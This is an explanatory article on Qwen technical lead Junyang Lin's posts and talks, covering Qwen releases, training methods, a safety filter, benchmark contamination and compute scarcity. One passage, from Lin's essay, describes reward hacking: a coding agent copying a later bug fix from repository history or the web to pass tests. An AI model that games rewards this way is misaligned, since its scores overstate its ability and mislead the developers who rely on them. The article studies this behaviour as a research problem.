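# Junyang Lin's posts on X about Qwen and Chinese open models

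## Junyang Lin, Qwen and what the account posted

Junyang Lin, who goes by Justin in English, is a Chinese AI researcher. Until March 2026 he was the technical lead of Qwen, a family of AI models from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. He now runs Pragmatik Labs, a start-up in Shanghai. Qwen's models range from ones small enough for a phone to ones that need a whole server, and Alibaba lets anyone download most of them. By September 2026 users had downloaded them three billion times and built about 300,000 derivative models, according to DoNews' *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026).

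While at Alibaba, Lin used his X account, @JustinLin610, to announce and explain these models, and sometimes to apologise for them. His posts vary a lot in their value as evidence. Readers could check a release announcement by looking for the model, and could test part of a technical explanation against the published files. His remarks about how much computing power Alibaba had, or why it gave models away, rest on his word because outsiders can rarely check them.

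### Career

Lin earned a master's degree in linguistics at Peking University and joined DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, in 2019, according to *Qwen AI Head Quits* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the business news service Yicai. Before Qwen, he worked on language generation for search on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In 2025 he became the youngest employee at P10, one of Alibaba's highest technical ranks.

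Sources differ on when Lin became Qwen's lead. Cheng, in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, wrote that Lin took over in 2022, after the previous head, Zhou Chang, left. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) also puts Lin in charge from late 2022 but dates Zhou's departure to 2024. The digest deserves little weight because it gives two dates for Lin's exit, March 2025 and March 2024. Lahiri (2026), drawing on TechCrunch in *Alibaba Shock*, wrote that Lin joined the Qwen team only in April 2023.

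Naming may explain part of the disagreement. Alibaba introduced the Qwen brand in April 2023, but the team was already building large models, so Lin could have led the work in 2022 and "joined Qwen" a few months later. This doesn't explain the two dates for Zhou. It seems safe to say that Lin was leading the technical work by 2024. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) counts him as key to the team's downloadable releases from that year on.

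The date of his exit is better established, although reports give both 3 and 4 March 2026. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*, an English account of reporting by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr, says Lin resigned on the afternoon of 3 March and announced it on X at 00:11 Beijing time on 4 March, when it was still 3 March in Europe and America. The full post read, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen."

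He gave no reason there. LatePost, citing unnamed people, described a reorganisation as a likely factor in the decision. Lin's team had handled pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data), post-training (further training that shapes how it answers, reasons and acts) and its own infrastructure. Alibaba planned to split that work among separate units, which would have left Lin managing less. This explanation fits his stated preference for keeping the stages close together. Developers abroad responded to his departure with many tributes.

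Alibaba later put Dayiheng Liu in charge of Qwen's language models, as The Information reported in *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Liu first appeared publicly as Qwen's head at the company's cloud conference on 22 September. Any posts by Lin about Qwen since the spring are therefore the views of a well-informed former employee.

In June 2026 Lin still described himself on his website as an independent researcher. On 11 August he announced Pragmatik Labs on X. The company works on agents for software and physical machines, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps. In *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*, Dina (2026) reported that the venture firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG led the first investment round and that Tencent joined it. In his post, Lin also thanked a fourth backer, the Shanghai Engine Fund, a 10-billion-yuan fund that the city government finances entirely.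 Dina found no mention of this backer in the major coverage, so for a while the post was the only public source for the state's stake.

The August round valued the company at $2 billion. By November it was valued at $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report citing people familiar with the deal. The new round raised only tens of millions of dollars, so the higher valuation is based on the sale of a very small stake.

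### The account and what survives of it

The account had about 88,000 followers in June 2026. Lin wrote in quick, informal English, often without capital letters. Much of what he posted was release news, but he also acknowledged bugs and answered developers' questions about the models.

The accessible record of Lin's posts is incomplete. Public archives keep mainly the posts that somebody attached to a news story, so posts about launches and his resignation survive well, while replies to developers about faulty files mostly do not. The archives also often cut posts off mid-sentence, which may remove a qualification, since Lin often put his in the second half. An archived fragment is best treated as a lead and checked against established reporting where that exists.

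Even then, there are small differences. Willison and Caixin both reproduce the resignation post in lower case, whereas Zhang adds capitals, as a copy editor would, which doesn't change the meaning. Lin's Chinese posts on WeChat need more care, as English reports sometimes describe them only as "social media" posts. On the afternoon after he resigned, he told his colleagues on WeChat to carry on as planned. Geopolitechs also quotes him as saying "Everything's fine", where the machine translation that Willison used has "no problem". Both phrases are translations of what Lin wrote on WeChat, not quotations from X.

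### Open weights, hosted models and the names

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. Lin usually called such models "open source", meaning that their weights had a permissive licence. Software developers normally expect "open source" to include everything they need to inspect and rebuild a program. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and customers use it through an app or a paid programming interface (an API).

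Many Qwen names also include the model's size. "397B-A17B" means that the model has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for any one token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes at a time. This design is called mixture-of-experts because each layer contains many small sub-networks, or "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lists 60 layers and 512 experts. The router chooses ten, and one more always runs. Because only about 4% of the parameters are used for a given token, the model takes much less computation to run than its total size would suggest.

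The operator still has to store all the experts, because the router may select any of them. *Qwen3.5* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the full download as 807 gigabytes. Models without an "A" part in their names, such as Qwen3.5-9B, use all their parameters every time.

### The releases

The table lists the main releases from Lin's last fourteen months at Alibaba, the claim made about each, and what the company published.

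| Date | Model | Claim at release | Status | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Beats the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on several tests | Hosted only | None, as there were no weights to license |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Rivals DeepSeek in maths and coding; all models open | Open weights | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Qwen's largest model so far, over a trillion parameters | Hosted only | None, as there were no weights to license |
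| September 2025 | Qwen3-VL | Reads images and video as well as text | Open weights | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Flagship quality with 17 billion active parameters | Open weights | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-Plus | Hosted version of the 397B model, with longer context and tools | Hosted only | Alibaba's terms of service |
| March 2026 | Qwen3.5 small models (0.8B to 9B) | Capable models for phones and similar devices | Open weights | Apache 2.0 |

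Apache 2.0 is a standard permissive licence. It lets people use, change and sell what they download, as long as they keep the legal notices.

Not all Qwen models have been open, as the two "Max" rows show. Alibaba introduced Qwen as a closed service in April 2023 and released the first weights that August. It then continued to release both open and closed models. Cheng counted more than 400 open models since 2023 and also described closed flagship models that Alibaba Cloud depended on for revenue.

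A statement about openness could also go out of date within months. At the April 2025 launch Alibaba told reporters that all its Qwen3 models were open source, as Ding (2025), in *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*, recorded. That was correct for the models it launched that day. By September the same generation included Qwen3-Max-Preview, which nobody outside could download, and anyone still repeating the April sentence was wrong. (Qwen3 also put quick answers and long reasoning into one model with a switch between them, a design that the team soon reversed.)

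Release dates can differ by a day between sources. Qwen's news log lists the 397B model on 16 February 2026, three mid-sized models on 24 February and the four small ones on 2 March. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models, found that one outside tracker lists the large model on 16 February and another on 17 February. Time zones are probably the cause, as with the resignation date.

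### One post about Qwen3.5

The February launch confused people because it introduced two names, only one of which referred to a downloadable model. In a post that Willison quoted, Lin explained that "Qwen3-Plus is a hosted API version of 397B." He said that the 397B model handles 256K tokens natively while Plus handles a million, and that Plus adds web search and a code interpreter, which Qwen Chat users could get in the app's "Auto" mode.

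Lin's post opens by calling the product "Qwen3-Plus", but its name is Qwen3.5-Plus, as he wrote in the next sentence. His description is otherwise accurate. Qwen's model card describes Plus as the hosted version of the 397B model, with a million-token context by default and official built-in tools. Alibaba Cloud's official announcement, *Qwen3.5*, lists the same two features.

The longer context is less exclusive to Plus than the post might suggest. A context window is the amount of text, input and output together, that a model can take into account. According to the card, the open model handles 262,144 tokens natively (256 × 1,024, hence "256K"), and users can extend this to 1,010,000 by changing a setting that rescales how the model encodes each token's position, here by a factor of four. The common open tools apply the same rescaling whatever the length of the text. Qwen warns that this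 may hurt performance on shorter texts and advises users to switch it on only for long documents. Plus customers get the million tokens without this setup, while anyone running the weights has to configure the model and find enough memory for the longer context.

The open model can produce requests to search the web or run code, but whoever runs the model must connect it to a search engine and a safe place to run the code. Alibaba supplies both with Plus.

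Willison called one of the two models open weights and the other proprietary. That is a fair description of what customers can obtain, but it can suggest that Alibaba was holding back a better model. According to Lin and the company, the proprietary part was the service around the model. The card reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* also pairs that smaller open model with a hosted version, Qwen3.5-Flash, which has the same million-token default context and built-in tools. Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max-Preview differed because neither had a downloadable counterpart.

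Outsiders still can't verify Alibaba's claim that Plus runs the same weights. Willison asked both versions for his usual test drawing, a pelican on a bicycle, and got pictures of similar quality. This is consistent with Lin's statement, but the test is unlikely to reveal a modest difference. A hosted model, unlike a downloaded file, can also change after launch without its name changing. Alibaba Cloud's documentation lists "qwen3.5-plus" as equivalent to a version dated 15 February 2026, and a customer who wants repeatable results would do well to request the dated version.

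### What a release post can prove

Outsiders can easily check that an announced open-weight model exists, how big it is and what its licence allows, without trusting Lin or Alibaba. The files for the 397B model were on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. At two bytes per parameter, 397 billion parameters should take up about 794 gigabytes, close to the 807 that Willison reported. SemiAnalysis found the text of the Apache 2.0 licence in the repository. Outsiders can check much less about a hosted model. Customers can confirm that the service answers and how much text it accepts, but they can't verify Alibaba's figure of a trillion parameters for Qwen3-Max.

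Claims to be better than other models are harder to settle, even for someone who has the weights, because scores depend on how the tester sets up the test. In Alibaba Cloud's own results for Qwen3.5, the 397B model scored 69.0 on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, when the testers trimmed older search results from its memory in one way. It scored 78.6 when they used the same method as two Chinese rivals, one of which, Kimi K2.5, scored 74.9. The higher Qwen score is the like-for-like figure and puts it ahead of Kimi K2.5, while the lower one puts it behind.

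The lead is less clear on BabyVision, a test of basic visual reasoning. The model scored 52.3 with a code interpreter and 43.3 without one, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7. Alibaba Cloud noted the interpreter for its own score but did not state whether Gemini had one, so the lead may be real but the published scores don't establish it.

The company's comparisons with its own older models can be unreliable too. Qwen3.5 scored 79.9 on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images. The older Qwen3-VL scored 54.7 according to the announcement but 72.5 according to the model card, so the improvement is either 25 points or 7. The same discrepancy appears on a second medical test, PMC-VQA, where the gain is either 23 points or 8.

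Alibaba Cloud reported that the 397B model matches the much larger base version of Qwen3-Max and generates text 8.6 to 19 times as fast, depending on the length of the context. Outsiders can time the open model on their own machines, but they can't check the speed comparison because Alibaba never released Qwen3-Max's weights. LatePost reported that some Alibaba executives considered Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product".

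## What he said about how Qwen models were trained

On X, Lin usually wrote only a sentence or two about training, often around the time of a release. He explained more in a 2025 conference talk and in an essay he published on his own site after leaving Alibaba. The best check on these accounts is the team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which names Lin as a core contributor. Because his own team wrote the report, agreement with it is better evidence that he was consistent than that he was right.

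### The short posts

When Qwen3 came out in April 2025, Lin wrote on X about the unglamorous problems in building it, such as keeping reinforcement learning stable and balancing the training data. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs. To train Qwen3's reasoning, the team used 3,995 problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and an algorithm called GRPO made the better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

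This process can fail if the model settles too early on one way of answering and stops trying alternatives. To prevent this, the team controlled the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, so that it stayed level or rose steadily. The largest model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps, and the team reported that nobody had to adjust the settings during the run.

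To work on the balance Lin mentioned, the team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data by subject, educational value and safety, and tried different mixtures on small models. The technical report explains this method but doesn't give the final mixture, so readers can't repeat the work.

In September 2025 Lin wrote on X that Qwen3-Max felt smarter than its benchmark scores showed and this had made him more confident in scaling (training bigger models on more data). According to the transcript in AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen* (2025), he had already defended scaling on stage, telling developers that there was "still much room" in pretraining, partly because the team had good data that it hadn't yet used or cleaned properly.

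Qwen's critics had made nearly the opposite complaint, that its models did better on benchmarks than in actual use. In *Latest open artifacts (#12)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) described Qwen as historically one of the "benchmark-maximizing labs", though they thought its newer models held up better in ordinary testing. Lin may have been right about Qwen3-Max, but he was judging his own team's product, and outsiders can't download the model to compare it with a smaller one trained the same way.

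### Active and total parameters

Lin also told the conference that the future belonged to mixture-of-experts models. The share of parameters that such a model uses for each token shows how sparse it is:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share | Weights at two bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | 470 GB |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 billion | 3 billion | 3.8% | 160 GB |
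| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% | 794 GB |

For each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Qwen3-235B-A22B therefore needs about 44 billion operations per token, compared with 470 billion if it used every parameter. This estimate leaves out some computation that long texts add. Memory still has to hold every expert, so Qwen3.5-397B-A17B needs about 70% more memory for its weights than Qwen3-235B-A22B, even though it does less computation per token.

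Operators can reduce the memory a model needs by storing each parameter less precisely. VentureBeat estimated that a version of the 235B model with one byte per parameter would run on four of Nvidia's H100 processors instead of eight. This saving doesn't depend on sparsity, so a model that always uses all its parameters could benefit too.

The team's results suggest that sparsity reduces quality only slightly. Before post-training, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 81.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 59.0 on the mathematics test MATH. Qwen3-14B, which uses all its parameters, scored 81.1 and 62.0. The sparse model got similar results with about a fifth of the computation per token and twice the memory. Developers can rerun these tests on the published models. Smol AI, a newsletter, reported that Qwen3-Next was about ten times cheaper to train than earlier models, but only Alibaba has the records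 that would confirm this.

### Hybrid thinking and its reversal

At the start of 2025, many in the Qwen team wanted one model that could both answer directly, as an instruct model does, and reason at length first, as a thinking model does. Lin described this aim in his essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Ideally, the model would also judge from the question how much reasoning it needed. Qwen3 achieved part of this, with a switch that let the user choose between the two modes. The team produced it in four post-training stages:

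1. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on long worked solutions in mathematics, code, logic and science, leaving out problems that an older Qwen model could solve without reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to the 3,995 checkable problems.
3. It fine-tuned the model on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning, a stage that the team called "thinking mode fusion". Users could then type "/think" or "/no_think" to choose a mode.
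4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time to more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

Only the 235B and 32B models went through all four stages. The team trained the smaller models to imitate the larger ones, which took less computing time and worked better. In a test on the 8B model, imitation took 1,800 hours of processor time and brought its AIME 2024 score to 74.4, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours and reached 67.6.

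As a side effect of the third stage, the model could answer from unfinished reasoning if software cut the reasoning short and told it to answer, although the team hadn't trained it to do so. This let users set a "thinking budget", a limit on the number of reasoning tokens. On stage, Lin said that the AIME 2024 score rose from just over 40 with a very small budget to more than 80 with 32,000 tokens. He also suggested that Qwen3 might be the first open model to combine the two modes, but that was probably wrong. Lambert and Brand wrote that Qwen had popularised the idea but not introduced it.

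Combining the modes made the 32B model slightly worse at maths and programming. Between the end of the second stage and the end of the fourth, its score in thinking mode fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME 2024, a maths test, and from 68.4 to 65.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its score for following instructions rose from 73.0 to 85.0 over the same period. The team suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss for the sake of versatility.

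In July 2025 Qwen's official X account wrote, "we decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode." The account said that the team had talked to the community and would train instruct and thinking models separately to get the best quality. Later that month Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, noted that Qwen had released the two versions of its 30B model a day apart, and called the split a reversal of April's approach.

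Lin explained the problem more fully in his essay eight months later. He wrote that the hard part was the data, because the two modes need examples of conflicting behaviour. Companies that use an instruct model to label or rewrite thousands of documents want short, cheap answers in a fixed format. A thinking model has to learn to use more tokens on hard problems and explore different approaches. If the team mixed the examples carelessly, the reasoning became bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers became less reliable and more expensive. "We did not get everything right," he admitted. He added that the split also made commercial sense because many customers still wanted a cheap instruct model for bulk work.

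The published scores only modestly support this explanation. The 32B model lost less than three points on each of the two hard tests, and part of that loss came from the final stage. The team also didn't publish results for an otherwise identical model trained only to answer directly, which would have shown what the instruct side lost. VentureBeat reported a much larger change after the split, with the new 235B instruct model scoring 51.8 on LiveCodeBench, up from 32.9 for the old model. But the team had also had three more months to improve its training, so the split can't explain the whole gain.

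Other developers thought that combining the modes was worth the trouble. Lin cited Anthropic, which introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a hybrid model with a thinking budget and argued that reasoning shouldn't need a separate model. He also cited two Chinese examples, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Qwen again offered both modes in Qwen3.5 in February 2026. In his essay the following month, Lin didn't explain how the team had dealt with the conflict in the data, but he did say that a good combination would need a smooth range of effort instead of two personalities stitched together.

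### From reasoning to agents

Most of Lin's essay, published on 26 March 2026, is about what should follow reasoning models. He argued that long private reasoning would give way to "agentic thinking", in which a model reasons in order to act, sees what happens and changes its plan. Developers would then have to train the model together with its environment, meaning the browsers, terminals, search engines and other software it works in.

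This makes reinforcement learning slower. When a model solves a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer almost at once. A coding agent has to run its code against tests, perhaps many times, to finish one attempt, or "rollout". The processors generating the attempts stall while the tests run, and those updating the model have too few finished attempts to use. Lin proposed separating the two jobs more cleanly so that one doesn't hold up the other. He also wanted researchers to put as much care into environments as they had once put into varied training data, making them realistic, stable and hard to exploit.

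Lin considered reward hacking the hardest problem. A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Lin gave the example of a coding agent that exploits future information in a repository, which stores a project's code and its history. If a developer asks the agent to fix a bug that somebody has already fixed, and the later fix is still in the history, the agent can copy it and pass every test. Training would then reward the agent for looking up the answer, and its score would overstate its ability to repair code. A model with web search could cheat in much the same way. Lin pointed out that the tools that make an agent useful also give it more ways to hack its reward.

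The essay contains no measurements, so it's better read as an experienced developer's judgement than as a finding. Lin was already interested in agents before his departure. He ended his 2025 talk by saying that the field was moving from "training models to training agents", and Qwen3's fourth stage already included tasks in which the model used tools and received real feedback. The essay puts more emphasis on cheating, however. In the 2025 technical report, the team wrote that well-designed rules for scoring answers could prevent reward hacking. Such rules can confirm that a program passes its tests, but not that the agent worked out the solution itself.

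### Safety work and Qwen3Guard

In September 2025, Lin wrote on X that people knew little about Qwen's safety work. The team had shared little information about it. The main evaluations in the Qwen3 technical report cover knowledge, human preferences, reasoning, coding and languages, with no separate category for safety.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which the team published that autumn, describes a set of separate models that check what users ask and what a chatbot answers, in up to 119 languages. One version judges a whole request or response. The other checks each token as the chatbot writes, so an operator can stop a harmful answer partway through. The categories include violence, self-harm, personal information and "politically sensitive topics", which the team defined as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures.

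Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", which covers cases where reasonable policies differ. To find these cases, the team trained strict and lenient classifiers on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and marked texts as controversial when the classifiers disagreed. Operators can choose a strict setting, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose one, which lets it through.

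The team claimed the best results to date, but for English requests this depends on how it calculated the average. It reported an average F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, of 90.0 for the 8B model across seven tests, ahead of 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard. For each test, the team counted whichever setting scored higher. With one setting throughout, the model averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard. The team's method is somewhat reasonable, because the tests follow different policies and an operator would choose a setting to suit its own. The advantage is clearer for chatbots' answers, where the 4B model beats its closest listed rival by almost four points on the strict setting alone.

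Qwen3Guard supports Lin's suggestion that the team was doing safety work few people knew about. But because it is a filter, its scores don't show how the main Qwen models behave on their own, and anyone who downloads those models can run them without a filter.

### Random rewards and leaked test problems

Two studies from 2025 raised doubts about what reinforcement learning was teaching Qwen models. The first, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the generation before Qwen3. The study varied only what earned a reward, then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model had scored 49.4% before this training.

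| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. The same approach mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models, which improved little or got worse. Shao and colleagues pointed to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were useless.

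Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model had been trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, while Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, published after the model's release, its rate fell to zero. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data, although they could easily have been included by accident, since copies are all over the web.

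It's less clear that memorised problems explain the gains from random rewards. Both groups traced those gains to GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability, typically 20% up or down. Random rewards push a token up as often as down, but the limit stops these pushes from cancelling out. Once a token has risen past its limit, the algorithm ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones. After a large fall, it does the reverse. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 gets pulled back if it leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.6. For one that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the only correction is upward. Over time, random rewards make the model's most likely outputs even more likely. This would raise accuracy whether those outputs came from memorised answers or a helpful habit of writing code.

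To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, while random ones gave no reliable gain. They concluded that contamination was the main cause. That may go too far, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics and they also had to use a different kind of reward, with partial credit for close answers. But Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest contamination. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, adds a third possibility, that stronger models benefit more, and describes the question as open.

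According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), in its 2024 technical report on Qwen2.5-Math, which Lin co-wrote, the Qwen team acknowledged a risk of contamination from the close similarity between the MATH dataset's training and validation problems. The report predates both studies, so it isn't a reply to either.

Lin and the Qwen team often used AIME 2024 to show that reinforcement learning worked. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, before post-training, could complete a third of that year's problems from the first 60% of the text, so some of the high scores may reflect memory. But none of the Qwen3 models they tested could do this for AIME 2025, and the Qwen team reported 81.5 for its largest model on that test, close to its 85.7 on AIME 2024. Qwen3's mathematical ability therefore looks real, even if AIME 2024 was a poor way to measure it.

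Outsiders can't settle how much the leaks mattered without the training data. The team disclosed that it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, including synthetic text generated by Qwen2.5-Math. That text might contain problems the older model had memorised, but nobody outside Alibaba can search it. Outsiders can't test Lin's explanation of hybrid thinking either, because they would need the examples that the team mixed together. OLMo's developers published their training data, so a researcher can search it for a particular test problem. With Qwen, researchers can only see what the model reproduces, which doesn't tell them how often a problem appeared in the training data or whether its solution appeared with it.

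## What he said about open release and scarce computing power

Lin gave his fullest account of why the Qwen team released its models, and of how little computing power it had, on stage at the AGI-Next summit rather than on X. Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held the summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026.

Lin gave a talk there and then joined a panel. He spoke Chinese, so the English quotations are translators' wording. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* is an abridged translation of a transcript by the Chinese tech account Cyber Zen Heart. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* covers only the panel. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) is a rough English version of a transcript by another Chinese outlet, QbitAI.

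### Why the team released its weights

In his talk, Lin said that people often asked why the team released its models, and that "a lot of things came together through chance and circumstance." He then told several stories about particular models.

One was about a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The team had built it in 2023 for its own pretraining experiments because it didn't have enough computing power to run every test on a 7B model. A junior colleague suggested releasing it. Lin objected that it was almost unusable, but the colleague replied that many master's and PhD students also lacked the computing power to experiment on a 7B model, and that a smaller one would help them graduate on time. A 1.8B model needs about a quarter as much computation per token as a 7B model. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 3.6 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the 7B model.

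Phone manufacturers then told the team that 7B was too big for them and 1.8B too small, and asked for something between 3B and 4B, which Lin said was easy to do. Other requests were for languages. Korean friends who were working on a model called Solar told him they hadn't used Qwen because it didn't understand any Korean. He was hurt, looked into it and found the problem simple to fix. Friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. Qwen3 covered 119 languages and dialects, although Lin said African languages were still missing because the data was hard to collect.

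He also described a fault that outside developers had found in an image-editing model. When they asked it to remove a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture shifted slightly and no longer lined up with the original, which made the result useless for precise editing. Lin said his team would never have thought of the problem, and that fixing it became the main aim of the 2511 version.

These stories better explain why Qwen has so many sizes and languages than why its weights are public. Alibaba could have licensed a 4B model to phone makers privately, and Korean users would benefit from a hosted model that understood Korean. Customers of a hosted image editor could have reported the same fault. Only the students clearly needed weights they could download and experiment on without paying.

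Alibaba also had a commercial reason. Lin told the audience that Alibaba Cloud backed his team and that much of the team's business involved Alibaba Cloud's customers. Free weights can attract such customers because the models still need computers to run on. Someone who tries a small Qwen model for free may later rent Alibaba's servers to run a larger one, or pay for a hosted version. In *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, the journalist John Liu quotes the analyst Poe Zhao as saying that cloud providers like Alibaba "use open models to drive cloud adoption".

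Other analysts gave Liu different explanations. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the venture firm Leonis Capital, said Chinese companies had "no other choice" because neither consumers nor businesses in China pay for software. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia saw openness as protection against American sanctions, because people could keep using products built on a company's released models even if Washington sanctioned the company. Both were talking about Chinese developers in general, and Xiao's explanation fits Alibaba less well because Alibaba Cloud earned money from closed Qwen models.

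The company releases most of its models but keeps the largest "Max" ones to itself, which looks like a commercial decision. That doesn't contradict Lin's story about the students, as few of them could have run a model with a trillion parameters. Lin was describing how particular releases came about, while the analysts were explaining why a company would keep paying for them, which a technical lead doesn't decide alone.

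### The argument about compute

On the panel, Lin said that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times "ours." He added that OpenAI and other American companies put a huge amount of it into next-generation research. He said his own side was stretched because "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute."

The statement is ambiguous. "Ours" could mean China's compute or Alibaba's, and comparing countries can give a very different result from comparing companies. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* took it to mean national infrastructure. Lin didn't define "delivery" either. It presumably includes running models for customers, but it could also cover the training needed to release promised models on time. In Wallstreetcn's version, he says only that delivery "may" take up most of the compute.

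The split between research and delivery can make the gap in research compute larger than the gap in total compute. Suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a Chinese lab has 10 units and uses 20% for research. The American lab has ten times as much compute in total but 25 times as much for research (50 units versus 2). The research gap is the total gap multiplied by the ratio of the two research shares, here 10 × (50% ÷ 20%). If the total gap were a hundredfold and the shares stayed the same, the research gap would be 250-fold.

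The next table changes one thing at a time, starting from the same invented numbers.

| Hypothetical situation | American research units | Chinese research units | Research gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 2 | 25-fold |
| The Chinese lab's delivery work grows from 8 units to 9 | 50 | 1 | 50-fold |
| The Chinese lab doubles its compute to 20 units, and delivery stays at 8 | 50 | 12 | About 4-fold |
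| Both labs halve the compute that delivery needs | 75 | 6 | 12.5-fold |

When delivery takes up most of a lab's compute, small changes have large effects on research. One more unit of customer demand halves the Chinese lab's research, while doubling its total compute multiplies research by six.

Lin made a counterpoint himself, asking whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor. He said that rich labs sometimes waste processors on training runs that turn out to be useless, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and infrastructure together to get more out of what they have. He thought rich labs had little incentive to do this. The last row of the example supports his point, because the same saving on delivery triples the Chinese lab's research compute but raises the American lab's by only half.

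Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) similarly concluded that chip scarcity had probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese developers released openly. Qwen's sparse models are what one would expect from a team short of chips. But efficiency doesn't necessarily close the gap with richer labs, which can copy a Chinese team's published design and run it on far more processors.

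Lin hoped that a future model and chip could be designed together. He had missed a chance to do this in 2021, when Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models in three years would still be Transformers (the neural-network design behind nearly all language models) and still be multimodal, meaning able to handle images or sound as well as text. The team needed to know because a new chip took three years to produce. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. In 2026 the answer to both questions was yes, and he said he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

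Lin does not blame American export controls in any of the three translations of this answer. He came closest when he used another panellist's remark about lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, to introduce his point about joint design. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) nevertheless describes him in its headline as explaining "why US export controls give America edge over China in AI". Export controls are a plausible cause of the shortage, but the reporters added that explanation themselves.

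He also had reasons to stress the shortage. Any head of a research team would like more processors, and the panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, ended the discussion by appealing for more compute for young researchers. On the other hand, Alibaba sells computing power, so it can't have helped the company for one of its best-known engineers to say in public that it didn't have enough.

### The 20 per cent forecast

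Li asked the panellists how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called it "a dangerous question" and talked about compute and Americans' greater willingness to take risks. When Li pressed him, he answered, in ChinaTalk's translation, "I think it's 20%", and said that even this was very optimistic. Geopolitechs also gives 20%, and Wallstreetcn's transcript gives "about 20%".

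Most news reports gave 20% as an upper limit. The Decoder put the odds at less than 20%, as did OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US*. Business Today took the same figure from Bloomberg. Liu quoted Lin directly as saying "Below 20 percent" and then that 20% was already very optimistic.

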